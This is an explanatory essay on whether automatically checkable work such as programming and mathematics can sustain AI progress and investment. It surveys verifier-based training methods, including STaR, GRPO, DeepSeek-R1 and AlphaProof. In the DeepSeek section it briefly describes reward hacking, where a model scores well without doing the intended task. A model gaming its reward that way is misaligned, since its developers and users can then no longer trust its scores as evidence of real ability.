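# Can automatically checkable work such as programming and mathematics keep AI progress and its funding going?

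## What is the argument that checkable domains can carry AI progress?

A verifiable domain is a kind of work in which software can judge most answers cheaply and reliably. Programming and mathematics are the main examples, because a computer can run a program against tests and check a formal proof line by line. Since 2024, AI companies have relied heavily on such checks to train language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Programming has also become a lucrative use of those models. Some researchers and executives expect this training and the revenue from programming to sustain AI progress together, even if models stay weaker at work that software can't grade.

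A great deal of money depends on whether the argument is right. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the largest technology companies now commit hundreds of billions of dollars a year to capital expenditure, mainly data centres and chips. If the returns disappoint, the result could be another AI winter, a lasting fall in funding and interest after AI fails to meet expectations.

### From text prediction to checked answers

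A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and produces more text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network goes through an enormous body of mostly human writing and, at every point, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge, but it has learned by imitation. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner observes in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that imitation naturally settles around human performance.

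Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model receives a problem, writes out a chain of reasoning and an answer, and gets a score. Over many problems, training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely and the kinds that led to wrong answers less likely. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first of the "reasoning models" trained this way.

If people had to score every attempt, the model would get only as many attempts as the company could pay them to score, and hard problems need expensive specialists. Toner points out that when software does the scoring, computing power becomes the main limit on how long training can run. This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the scoring software is called the verifier. In a December 2025 review quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI,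 described RLVR as the major new training stage of that year. Part of his explanation was that RLVR added so much ability per dollar that companies gave it computing power they had meant for pre-training.

A verifier is also useful after training. A model can attempt a problem many times and return an attempt that passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that is right only 2% of the time would have about a 98% chance of finding a correct answer in 200 attempts. Without a verifier, somebody would have to pick the correct answer out of the 200.

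### What a verifier does

Suppose the task is to write a program that puts a list of numbers in ascending order. The verifier runs the program on a few hundred lists, including an empty one, one with repeated numbers and one with a million entries. It checks that no number in the output is larger than the one after it, and that the output contains exactly the numbers that went in. Without the second check, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. All this takes seconds and requires no information about how the program works.

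Tests only sample a program's behaviour, so a program can pass several hundred of them and fail on the next input. Formal proof is stricter. Lean is software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved, so an accepted proof covers every case of the theorem. Lean cannot check whether the theorem someone entered is the one they meant. Both checks are already ordinary practice. Cunningham (2025) notes in *LLM verification* that mathematicians run model-written proofs through Lean and programmers run model-written code through unit tests.

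Much of the training in mathematics uses a simpler check, an answer key. Yegon Kim distinguishes problems that come with their own tests from problems, such as those in mathematics competitions, that software can mark only if it has the known answer. The difference affects how far training can go, because somebody had to solve the competition problem before its answer could go into the key, whereas Lean can check a proof that nobody has seen before.

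Verifiers are attractive because checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. John D. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of two 1,000-digit prime numbers multiplied together. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Some claims, however, take longer to check than to make.

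Toner shows that having a right answer is not what makes a task easy to check. Whether a chemical reaction will yield a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding out takes a laboratory. A poem that must satisfy a list of constraints has no single right version, but it is fairly easy to check whether a given poem satisfies them.

### Two tests for whether a task is checkable

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), turned this observation into a forecast. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He gives five criteria:

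- objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- fast to verify: a check takes a few seconds
- scalable to verify: many checks can run at the same time
- low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely
- continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse.

The reasoning is that a network learns most when it can make many small adjustments and each one carries a lot of information about what worked. That seems sound, though the evidence for the law is weaker. Wei argues that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard test sets) that researchers have proposed, and that those benchmarks are easy to verify. But he also says that a benchmark that failed the first four criteria would struggle to become popular. The record therefore comes almost entirely from checkable tasks, so we can't tell from it how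 much worse AI does on others. "Proportional" is also loose, because nobody has defined a unit of verifiability. The law is better read as a rule of thumb with a plausible mechanism.

Wei adds that people can make a task more checkable by doing work beforehand, such as writing thorough test cases for a programming problem. He also points to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. It has worked on puzzles such as fitting eleven hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. In ordinary machine learning, success on one problem matters little unless it carries over to others, but solving a single problem is enough if that problem is valuable and still unsolved.

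In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Karpathy argues from the history of computing that traditional software automates what a programmer can specify, while neural networks automate what someone can verify. He asks how far an AI can "practice" a task, and sets three conditions on the environment, meaning the task as packaged for training. It must be resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). These conditions emphasize the attempt more than the verifier's law does, which focuses on the check. For example, everyone can agree within minutes whether a rocket has reached orbit, but it is hard to make many attempts because each one uses up a rocket.

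Applied to a contest program, a formal proof, a business plan and a novel, the two sets of conditions give roughly these results:

| Condition | Contest program | Formal proof | Business plan | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes, correct output | Yes, Lean accepts it | Partly: profit, but by when and at what risk? | No |
| Fast to verify | Seconds | Usually seconds or minutes | Months or years | Hours of reading |
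| Scalable to verify | Yes | Yes | No, each trial needs staff and capital | Only with many readers |
| Low noise | Yes, if the tests are thorough | Yes, if the statement is right | No, luck and competitors interfere | No, readers disagree |
| Continuous reward | Share of tests passed | Only by averaging over many attempts | Yes, in money, but late | Rough rankings |
| Resettable | Yes | Yes | No, the market has moved on | Yes |
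| Efficient | Yes | Yes | No | For writing, not for judging |
| Rewardable | Yes | Yes | No reliable automatic score | No reliable automatic score |

The business plan and the novel are hard to check automatically for different reasons. A business eventually produces a measurable result, but that result arrives late, depends heavily on luck and comes from a trial that nobody can repeat. A model can easily write a thousand drafts of a novel, but people don't agree on which is best. A second language model could act as judge instead, though Toner regards it as an open empirical question, for each type of problem, whether such a judge tracks what people care about.

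A programmer's job is also much less clearly defined than writing a contest program. When Patel pressed Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic (which makes Claude), on this in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei agreed that writing 90% of the lines of code is very different from doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks from end to end. Those tasks include setting up systems, testing features and writing memos, and some are much harder to score than a sorting program.

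### The argument in steps

The full argument has no canonical statement. Its parts come from several authors, not all of whom accept the conclusion, and together they run as follows:

1. Where a verifier exists, checked attempts supply training data with little human labelling.
2. Training on that data lets a model solve harder problems, and the checked solutions to those problems supply more data.
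3. Customers pay for models that program well.
4. The revenue, with the investment it attracts, funds the next and larger round of training.
5. Better programming also speeds up AI research, which consists largely of writing and running code.
6. Therefore funding need not wait until models are good at work that nobody can check automatically.

The argument contains three loops. Steps 1 and 2 form a data loop, in which a better model produces better training data for its successor. Catalini writes in *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity* that in mathematics and software, an easy check also generates the data for training the next model. Step 5 is a research loop. Catalini calls AI research "self-grading" because researchers can immediately measure whether a change has improved a model, though it remains disputed how much of research consists of changes that are so easy to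 measure. Steps 3 and 4 form a funding loop, which depends on decisions by customers and investors that no AI company controls.

The loops depend on each other, and the argument's requirements look most demanding in the link between data and funding. Amodei told Patel that scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise log-linearly with the length of reinforcement learning, which means each equal gain in score multiplies the training needed by the same factor. If one gain takes ten times the starting amount of training, the next takes a hundred times the starting amount. If this pattern holds, steady progress requires spending, or the computing each dollar buys, to keep multiplying.

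In his analysis of pre-training, *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov estimated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year. Chips delivered about 1.4 times more computing power per dollar each year, and bigger budgets accounted for the rest. At that pace, the largest system would cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026, $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thought the 2030 system would be unaffordable unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. If budgets stopped growing, computing power would grow only about 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take about 22 years.

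"Keeping investment going" can mean holding spending at a high level or multiplying it every year. Programming revenue might be enough for the first and still fall well short of the second. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had reached 100 million dollars by the end of 2023, 1 billion by the end of 2024 and 9 to 10 billion by the end of 2025. Those figures cover the whole company, of which programming is only a part, and he expected growth to slow. A company must also commit to data centres before the revenue arrives. Fortune reported that Amodei was spending more cautiously than his rivals because he thought even a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic.

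### The weak claim and the strong claim

Writers on this subject often conflate two claims. The weaker one is that checkable work earns enough to keep investment going. The stronger one is that training on checkable work leads to general ability, including the ability to write business plans and novels.

The weak claim depends mainly on customers paying for programming (step 3) and on those payments being large and early enough to fund more training (step 4). The data loop only has to work well enough to keep the product worth buying. Faster research would help but is not essential, and the claim does not require ability in uncheckable work.

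The strong claim needs much more from the data loop, which must keep adding ability without levelling off. It also needs a premise missing from the six steps, that skill a model gains on checked tasks transfers to tasks unlike them. Without that transfer, developers would have to find verifiers for most other kinds of work, or faster research would have to produce a training method that doesn't need them. Toner posed the same choice in 2025 as two questions, how many other areas software can learn to grade and how much ability spills over from the graded areas to the rest. She thought at least one answer had to be quite favourable for rapid progress to continue over the following couple of years. Nesov had doubts about the data loop itself, and thought RLVR might mostly draw out abilities the base model already had.

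Either claim can hold without the other. The method might be capable of reaching general ability, but the money might run out first. Or funding might continue without the method reaching general ability. This resembles the slow scenario that Steve Newman sketched around the end of 2024 in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, in which progress stays confined to neatly packaged problems with clear answers. He expected a limited effect because of Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster. If AI can take on a share *f* of a job and does that share *s* times as fast, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. If AI does half the job ten times as fast, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast, and no speed-up of that half, however large, can double the overall speed. Even so, Newman expected at worst a temporary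 pullback in investment and an end to exponentially growing budgets, which is much milder than an AI winter.

Amodei holds the strong claim. He told Patel that models already generalise substantially from tasks with checks to tasks without them, and he put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. The one fundamental doubt he admitted to was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a basic scientific discovery or writing a novel. If he is wrong, he said, models will do all the verifiable work and many of their skills will carry over to other work, but they will be unable to do some of it. The strong claim would then be false, but the weak one would still hold if the verifiable work was worth enough to customers.

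## How does a model produce and filter its own training data?

The data loop starts with a model's own attempts at problems. Suppose a company has 1,000 competition problems and the answer to each, but no worked solutions. The model writes 32 solutions to every problem, with some randomness in its choice of tokens so that the solutions differ. The verifier compares each final answer with the answer key. The company discards the solutions with wrong answers and fine-tunes the model on the rest, which means training it briefly on a small set of chosen text. Then it gives the improved model the same problems and repeats the process.

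Fine-tuning of this kind uses the same next-token prediction as pre-training, but the text is the model's own writing with the failures removed. Let *p*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the model writes solution *y* to problem *x*, and let *r* be 1 if the verifier accepts the solution and 0 if it doesn't. The new training set contains each solution in proportion to *r* × *p*(*y*|*x*). For example, a model might solve a problem by algebra 20% of the time and by geometry 10% of the time, and get it wrong otherwise. Two thirds of the accepted solutions will use algebra and one third geometry, and a model that imitated them perfectly would solve that problem every time. The training is also meant to make useful steps more likely on other problems, so that the second round yields solutions to some problems the model failed to solve in the first.

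### Two early versions

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran this cycle on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They had thousands of questions with answers but only about ten examples of written-out reasoning. The model wrote reasoning and an answer for each question, and the researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. In every round they trained the original model afresh on the newest set to limit overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on anything else.

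A problem that the model never solves adds nothing to the training set, so the cycle stalls once the model stops solving new ones. To fix this, the researchers gave the model the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it, a step they called rationalization. For example, one question was where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the options included a mouth, a fruit market and a grocery cart. With "grocery cart" marked as correct, the model only had to explain why. The researchers then removed this hint from the training example, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

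At first, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right. One round with hints raised that to 32%. Without hints, it generally did poorly on sums of one length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. After 16 rounds, accuracy on sums of up to five digits was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers without reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the method reached 72.5% with hints and 68.8% without, close to the 73.0% scored by a model thirty times larger. On school word problems, it reached only 10.1% after more than thirty rounds, and hints added only about half a percentage point.

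The starting model also has to be right more often than chance. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not start improving this way even on arithmetic. When guesses are often correct, as on yes-or-no questions, the accepted set includes many solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

The next year, researchers at Google DeepMind tried a similar cycle, ReST-EM, on larger models from the PaLM 2 family (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023, *Beyond Human Data*). They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark and 64 to each of 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS benchmark. They kept at most ten accepted solutions per problem so that easy problems would not crowd out hard ones.

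In mathematics, the later rounds helped a little. The largest model scored 41% on unseen MATH problems after the second round and 41.9% after the third. It scored 40.3% when the researchers instead collected three times as many solutions in a single round, so repeating the process helped more than collecting extra solutions at once. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second made the scores worse. Scores on the training problems kept rising, and the researchers suspected overfitting because the APPS programming set was only about a third the size of the MATH set. If they were right, the process needed more new problems, which people had to supply.

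Training on the model's own solutions also worked better than training on human ones, even with just one solution of either kind per problem. The researchers suggest that a model's own solutions may be closer to what it already tends to produce, and therefore easier to learn from.

The two teams disagreed about how to get more accepted solutions. Zelikman and colleagues preferred hints because they found that sampling with more randomness produced too many right answers with wrong reasoning. Singh and colleagues found the same problem with hints and preferred random sampling. They used different models and mostly different tasks, so both may have been right about their own case. Checking solutions against an answer key can't separate good reasoning from a lucky guess, which is one of several ways a verifier can mislead training.

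*EpiCaR* (2026) still uses STaR as its main iterative baseline, but notes that STaR often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The earlier scores are now out of date. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported 97.3% on a 500-problem version of MATH.

### Learning from the wrong answers too

STaR and ReST-EM discard failed attempts. RLVR can also train on them, by making wrong answers less likely. An influential method for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model being trained.

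For each problem, the model writes a group of answers and each answer receives a reward *r*. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The result *A* is the answer's advantage. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, estimates the expected reward with a second network that is typically about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves much of the memory and computing.

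If two of eight answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer then gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely, pushing each wrong answer about a third as hard as each correct one. The push on a correct answer is stronger when correct answers are rarer. If only one of the eight were correct, it would score about +2.65.

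The algorithm also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. GRPO maximises the group average of

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*) − β × *D*

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits and *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself. If ε were 0.2, a correct answer would earn no further credit once it had become 20% more likely. The constant β sets the price of drifting. *DeepSeekMath* applies the formula token by token, but the principle is the same.

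If all eight answers are correct, every reward is 1 and so is the mean. If all eight are wrong, the rewards and the mean are all 0. In both cases the numerator is zero for every answer, so the group provides no basis for preferring one answer over another, and the company has paid for eight attempts that don't help improve the model.

How often this happens depends on the pass rate *p*, the share of the model's attempts at a problem that are correct. Pass@k is the usual name for the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts, which as before is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of eight contains a correct answer only 1 − 0.99^8 of the time, or about 8%. A useful group also needs at least one wrong answer, so its probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* − *p*^*k*:

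| Pass rate on the problem | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | almost all |
| 90% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

Good training problems are therefore near the limit of what the model can do. Generating more answers per question widens the range of usable problems, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64, but each answer takes computing power. The limit moves as the model improves, so a problem it solves half the time today may later be useless for training.

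The formula for pass@k applies to one problem at a time. If a model always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half, it will still solve only 50% with eight attempts at each problem. Putting the average pass rate of 50% into the formula would wrongly give 99.6%.

Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, and its score on MATH rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The rewards came from a second trained model, which had learned from rule-based checks, so this was not strictly RLVR. Shao and colleagues also compared training on solutions from the starting model with training on solutions from the latest version of the model. The results were similar early on, but training on the latest version's solutions worked clearly better later, when they differed noticeably from the starting model's. That is a reason to sample continuously, rather than in a few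 large rounds as STaR and ReST-EM did.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1. The best-known public demonstration came from DeepSeek, which described two models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained the experimental one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying GRPO to a large base model without first showing it any worked solutions. It instructed the model only to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers.

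The rewards came from fixed rules. In mathematics, software compared the final answer with the known one. For programs, it ran a set of tests. A minor rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as judge because it had found that such judges are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task. The company also left out mathematical proofs because it considered their correctness hard to determine. Software such as Lean could check them, but only if they were written in a formal language.

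On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, DeepSeek's base model got 15.6% of answers right on the first attempt before reinforcement learning. After it, according to the January 2025 preprint, R1-Zero reached 71.0%, and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. The model's reasoning also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to revisit earlier steps, though no rule rewarded either change.

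The revised version that *Nature* published in September 2025 gives R1-Zero's AIME score as 77.9%, as does Nature Asia. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to tone down language that made the model sound human, and to add detail about its training data and safety. According to the supplementary material, training R1 cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The reinforcement learning therefore cost about a twentieth as much as the base model.

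The review also addressed a suspicion that DeepSeek had copied reasoning from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that its base model's training data included web pages containing AI-generated answers. Lewis Tunstall, a referee from the AI company Hugging Face, told *Nature* reporter Elizabeth Gibney that he could not be completely sure DeepSeek had not copied. He added that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested that the method was good enough without copying.

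Only the reinforcement learning was done without worked solutions. The base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek credits that earlier training for the model's ability to produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. The 15.6% starting score matters too, because a base model that almost never solved such problems would have produced very few useful groups of attempts.

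R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages. To train its successor, R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's solutions, kept those that were correct and readable, and had people and another model rewrite them in a clearer style. It fine-tuned the base model on these examples and then ran reinforcement learning. Next, it sampled new solutions from the resulting model, filtered them, and retrained the base model on them along with ordinary writing and question-answering data. It finished with more reinforcement learning.

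The first fine-tuning lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, which DeepSeek attributed to the small number of examples. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, only slightly higher than R1-Zero. The longer procedure mainly improved the model's ability to follow instructions and write answers that people could use.

Accepted solutions can also train a different model. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on reasoning that R1 had generated, and one with only 7 billion parameters reached 55.5% on AIME. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model this way worked better than applying reinforcement learning to it directly. A company can therefore run the search for solutions once, with its strongest model, and reuse the results to train smaller ones. A competitor that obtains those results can also train on them.

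R1 was only slightly better than DeepSeek's earlier model at making changes to large pieces of software, the kind of programming that customers mostly pay for. Tests for these changes existed, but they took so long to run that they delayed each round of training, so DeepSeek had not applied much reinforcement learning to such tasks. The tasks did not meet Wei's condition that a solution be "fast to verify".

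### Why filtered data need not cause model collapse

In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, a deterioration that sets in when each new model trains on text generated by the one before. *Nature* published the work in 2024. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) summarise the mechanism as a loss of the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution.

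The tails disappear because a random sample can miss rare things. Suppose a phrase occurs in one of every 1,000 texts, and the next model learns from 1,000 texts sampled at random. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. A model that learned only from those texts would have no way to recover the phrase. Over many generations, one rare thing after another is lost this way, while each model learns the previous model's errors as if they were correct.

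Seddik and colleagues proved, for a simplified statistical model of language, that collapse is unavoidable if every generation trains only on generated data. They also found that collapse can be avoided if the training data still includes real data and the generated share stays below a limit. Researchers have not settled how high that limit is in practice. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse, while *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which regularly adding new real data prevents it.

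None of these results assumes that anyone checks the generated data for correctness. A verifier, such as an answer key or a computer that runs the program, adds information from outside the model. Each yes-or-no verdict provides at most one bit. The amount is close to a full bit when the model succeeds half the time, but only about 0.08 bits at a pass rate of 1%, because the verdict is then nearly always the same. Over millions of attempts, this information adds up and steers the model towards correct answers instead of towards whatever the last model wrote most often.

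*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, tested this idea by training models on generated data for two tasks, calculating the eigenvalues of matrices (a standard computation in linear algebra) and summarising news articles. Performance collapsed on both tasks when the data was unfiltered, but selecting the data with a verifier, even an imperfect one, prevented the collapse. Two tasks are limited evidence, though the summarisation result is encouraging because news summaries have no answer key. R1-Zero is stronger evidence in one respect, because its score rose about fivefold over thousands of steps of training on its own attempts.

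Filtering protects correctness better than it protects variety. In the earlier example, the filter removed every wrong solution but left algebra twice as common as geometry. If a small sample contained no geometry, the next model would train only on algebra, just as the rare phrase dropped out of the texts. Restarting from the base model each round, as in STaR and ReST-EM, keeps such losses from building up in the network, though the new training set can still be narrower than the old one.

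Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, gives a rough measure of whether the model has lost its less common methods, because losing them makes extra attempts less useful. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM raised pass@k at every number of attempts they tried. *DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO made the model's most common answer correct more often but did not raise pass@k, so Shao and colleagues suggested that the training had brought out answers the model could already produce. Researchers still dispute whether that holds for later and much longer training.

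## Where do enough new problems come from?

A model learns nothing from a problem once every attempt succeeds, so the data loop uses up problems and needs harder ones as the model improves. When Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026, *BEHAVE*) trained a model on a fixed pool of 540 chip-design tasks, the model more often got every attempt at a task right later in the run.

Unsolved problems are plentiful, but a problem is useful for this kind of training only if it comes with a verifier. Developers have four main ways to get problems with verifiers.

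### Problems and tests that people wrote

Competition problems come with answer keys. In software, the usual source is a repository, which holds a project's code and the history of its changes. Suppose a programmer once fixed a bug and added tests for it. A developer can restore the code to its state before the fix and ask the model to repair it. The verifier then runs the tests that failed before the fix and passed after it, along with older tests that should still pass. Someone also has to install the other software the project needs to run. SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym are collections of tasks that people can run this way, according to *SWE-growth* (2026).

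Good bug reports with matching tests are limited in number, so developers also create bugs. *SWE-growth* describes two ways of doing this. SWE-smith plants artificial bugs in repositories on a large scale, while BugPilot gets more natural bugs from attempts to add features.

Many written problems have no recorded answer. One workaround is to treat the model's most common answer as correct. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compared this with training on the true answers, using five models of up to 8 billion parameters. With enough problems in a batch, the two methods adjusted the models in almost the same direction, even though the most common answer was often wrong.

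Their explanation is that errors on different problems push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. If chance reverses a fraction ε of the verdicts, the expected reward is 1 − ε for a correct answer and ε for a wrong one. The gap shrinks to 1 − 2ε, but correct answers still earn more on average as long as ε is below one half. At 30% reversals, the expected adjustment is 40% of its full size and points the same way. When the researchers reversed the same share of verdicts by a rule that favoured short wrong answers over long correct ones, the errors added up and training no longer pushed the model in the right direction. Voting should therefore fail on widely shared misconceptions. Training on true answers also gave better results than voting, so voting can stretch the supply of problems but can't replace a verifier.

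### Translating mathematics into Lean

Lean can check a proof of any theorem, but first somebody has to state the theorem in Lean. Experts have done this for only a tiny fraction of the problems written in ordinary language. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind automated the translation into Lean to train AlphaProof, its system for finding formal proofs.

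Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand, and the team fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemini model on them. The team then improved this translator with a cycle much like STaR. The translator attempted problems that already had an expert translation, and a version of AlphaProof that used little compute tried to prove that the new translation was equivalent to the expert's. Successful attempts became new training examples. During the project, the translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem.

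Many of these translations were wrong. On 50 representative olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was right 60% of the time (81% in algebra, but only 33% in combinatorics). But a wrong translation can still be a usable problem. If "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" is mistranslated as "every prime number is odd", AlphaProof can disprove the new statement by using 2 as a counterexample. The training system randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean could check either result.

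The system prioritized problems that AlphaProof had rarely tried or had solved only some of the time. It lowered a problem's priority once AlphaProof had proved it several times in a row, and it never repeated a problem that AlphaProof had disproved. By the end, AlphaProof had proved or disproved all but a fraction of the statements.

Producing the problems by translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), while the main reinforcement learning on them took about 80,000.

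When every attempt at a problem failed, Hubert and colleagues had Gemini write variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations and intermediate steps. For a statement about all whole numbers, for instance, a variant might cover only the even ones. The most promising variants served as starting points for more, in up to 15 rounds, until each problem had hundreds of thousands of variants. A copy of AlphaProof then trained on the problem and its variants together. Some variants were easy enough for it to prove, and learning to prove them could help it prove the original problem.

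Training on variants of a problem takes a lot of computing. Search alone solved 43.7% of past olympiad problems with 12 TPU-hours for each. Training on variants raised that to 58.3% but used 500 TPU-days for each, about a thousand times as much computing. The method also has a limit that more computing may not remove. Competition problems draw on a fixed set of concepts, and Hubert and colleagues note that research mathematics has to keep adding new ones.

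### Environments written by a model

A model can also write a program that both generates problems and checks the answers. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) started with about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling", and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write eight environments for each. Each environment contained code to generate problems at five levels of difficulty, put each problem into words and check an answer.

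In one environment, the program fills a square grid with random digits. The model has to find the path from the top left corner to the bottom right whose digits have the smallest sum, moving only right or down. Higher levels use bigger grids. The verifier computes the smallest sum with a standard algorithm and checks the model's answer against it. Claude never has to solve the puzzle by reasoning in words, so it can set puzzles that it would often get wrong.

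Claude also reviewed the environments for vague questions and loopholes. The researchers then had Claude attempt the problems and dropped any environment where its success rate did not fall as the difficulty rose. This removed environments whose problems were always easy or always impossible, and left 418 environments.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 16,000 problems generated from these environments raised its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, from 65.9% to 75.2%. When Claude supplied worked answers instead of verifiers, the score reached only 68.8%. Variety also mattered. With the same total number of problems, 400 environments gave 75.2%, while 100 gave 69.9% and 25 gave 71.2%.

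Three limitations make these gains somewhat less convincing. Claude produced many of the keywords after seeing sample problems from BIG-Bench Hard itself, so the training was related to the test. On a harder version of the test, the trained model scored 14.3%, only slightly above the 13.1% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. The environments also came from a much stronger model than the one being trained. A company training the world's strongest model has no stronger one to use, although writing a checker can be easier than solving the problems it checks.

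### Self-play

DeepMind's program AlphaZero surpassed human players at chess and Go by playing against itself. Its opponent improved whenever it did, so it never ran out of suitably difficult games. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to get the same effect in programming by having one model both set and solve problems.

The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. For example, a program that removes duplicates from a list and sorts the rest turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The system makes a problem by hiding one of the three parts, so the model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python provides the correct output, so the model doesn't have to solve a problem to create it. The system accepts a problem only if the program runs without error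 and gives the same output twice.

The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer. The problem-setter's reward depends on *s*, the share of attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − *s* if some attempts succeed and some fail, and 0 if all succeed or all fail.

The reward for a problem is 0.875 if the model solves it once in eight attempts, 0.5 if it solves it four times, and zero if it solves it every time or never. A single success gives the highest reward, but a problem that hard may not be solved at all. For a problem with pass rate *p*, the expected reward from *k* attempts is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With eight attempts, this is highest when *p* is about 26%, so the reward favors problems that the model solves about a quarter of the time. As the model improves, the problems have to get harder to keep the pass rate near that level.

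Zhao and colleagues started the system with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in code improved from 40.2% to 50.4% on a combined average of programming and mathematics tests, slightly ahead of similar models trained on thousands of human-written problems. Among code models of the same family, gains grew with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on what the model has already learned.

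"Zero data" refers only to the problems, because the model had already been pre-trained on human text and code. Yuxiang Wei, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, that a person alone with a Python interpreter could learn everything about Python but not what is in the world's software projects. They therefore ran self-play inside real repositories.

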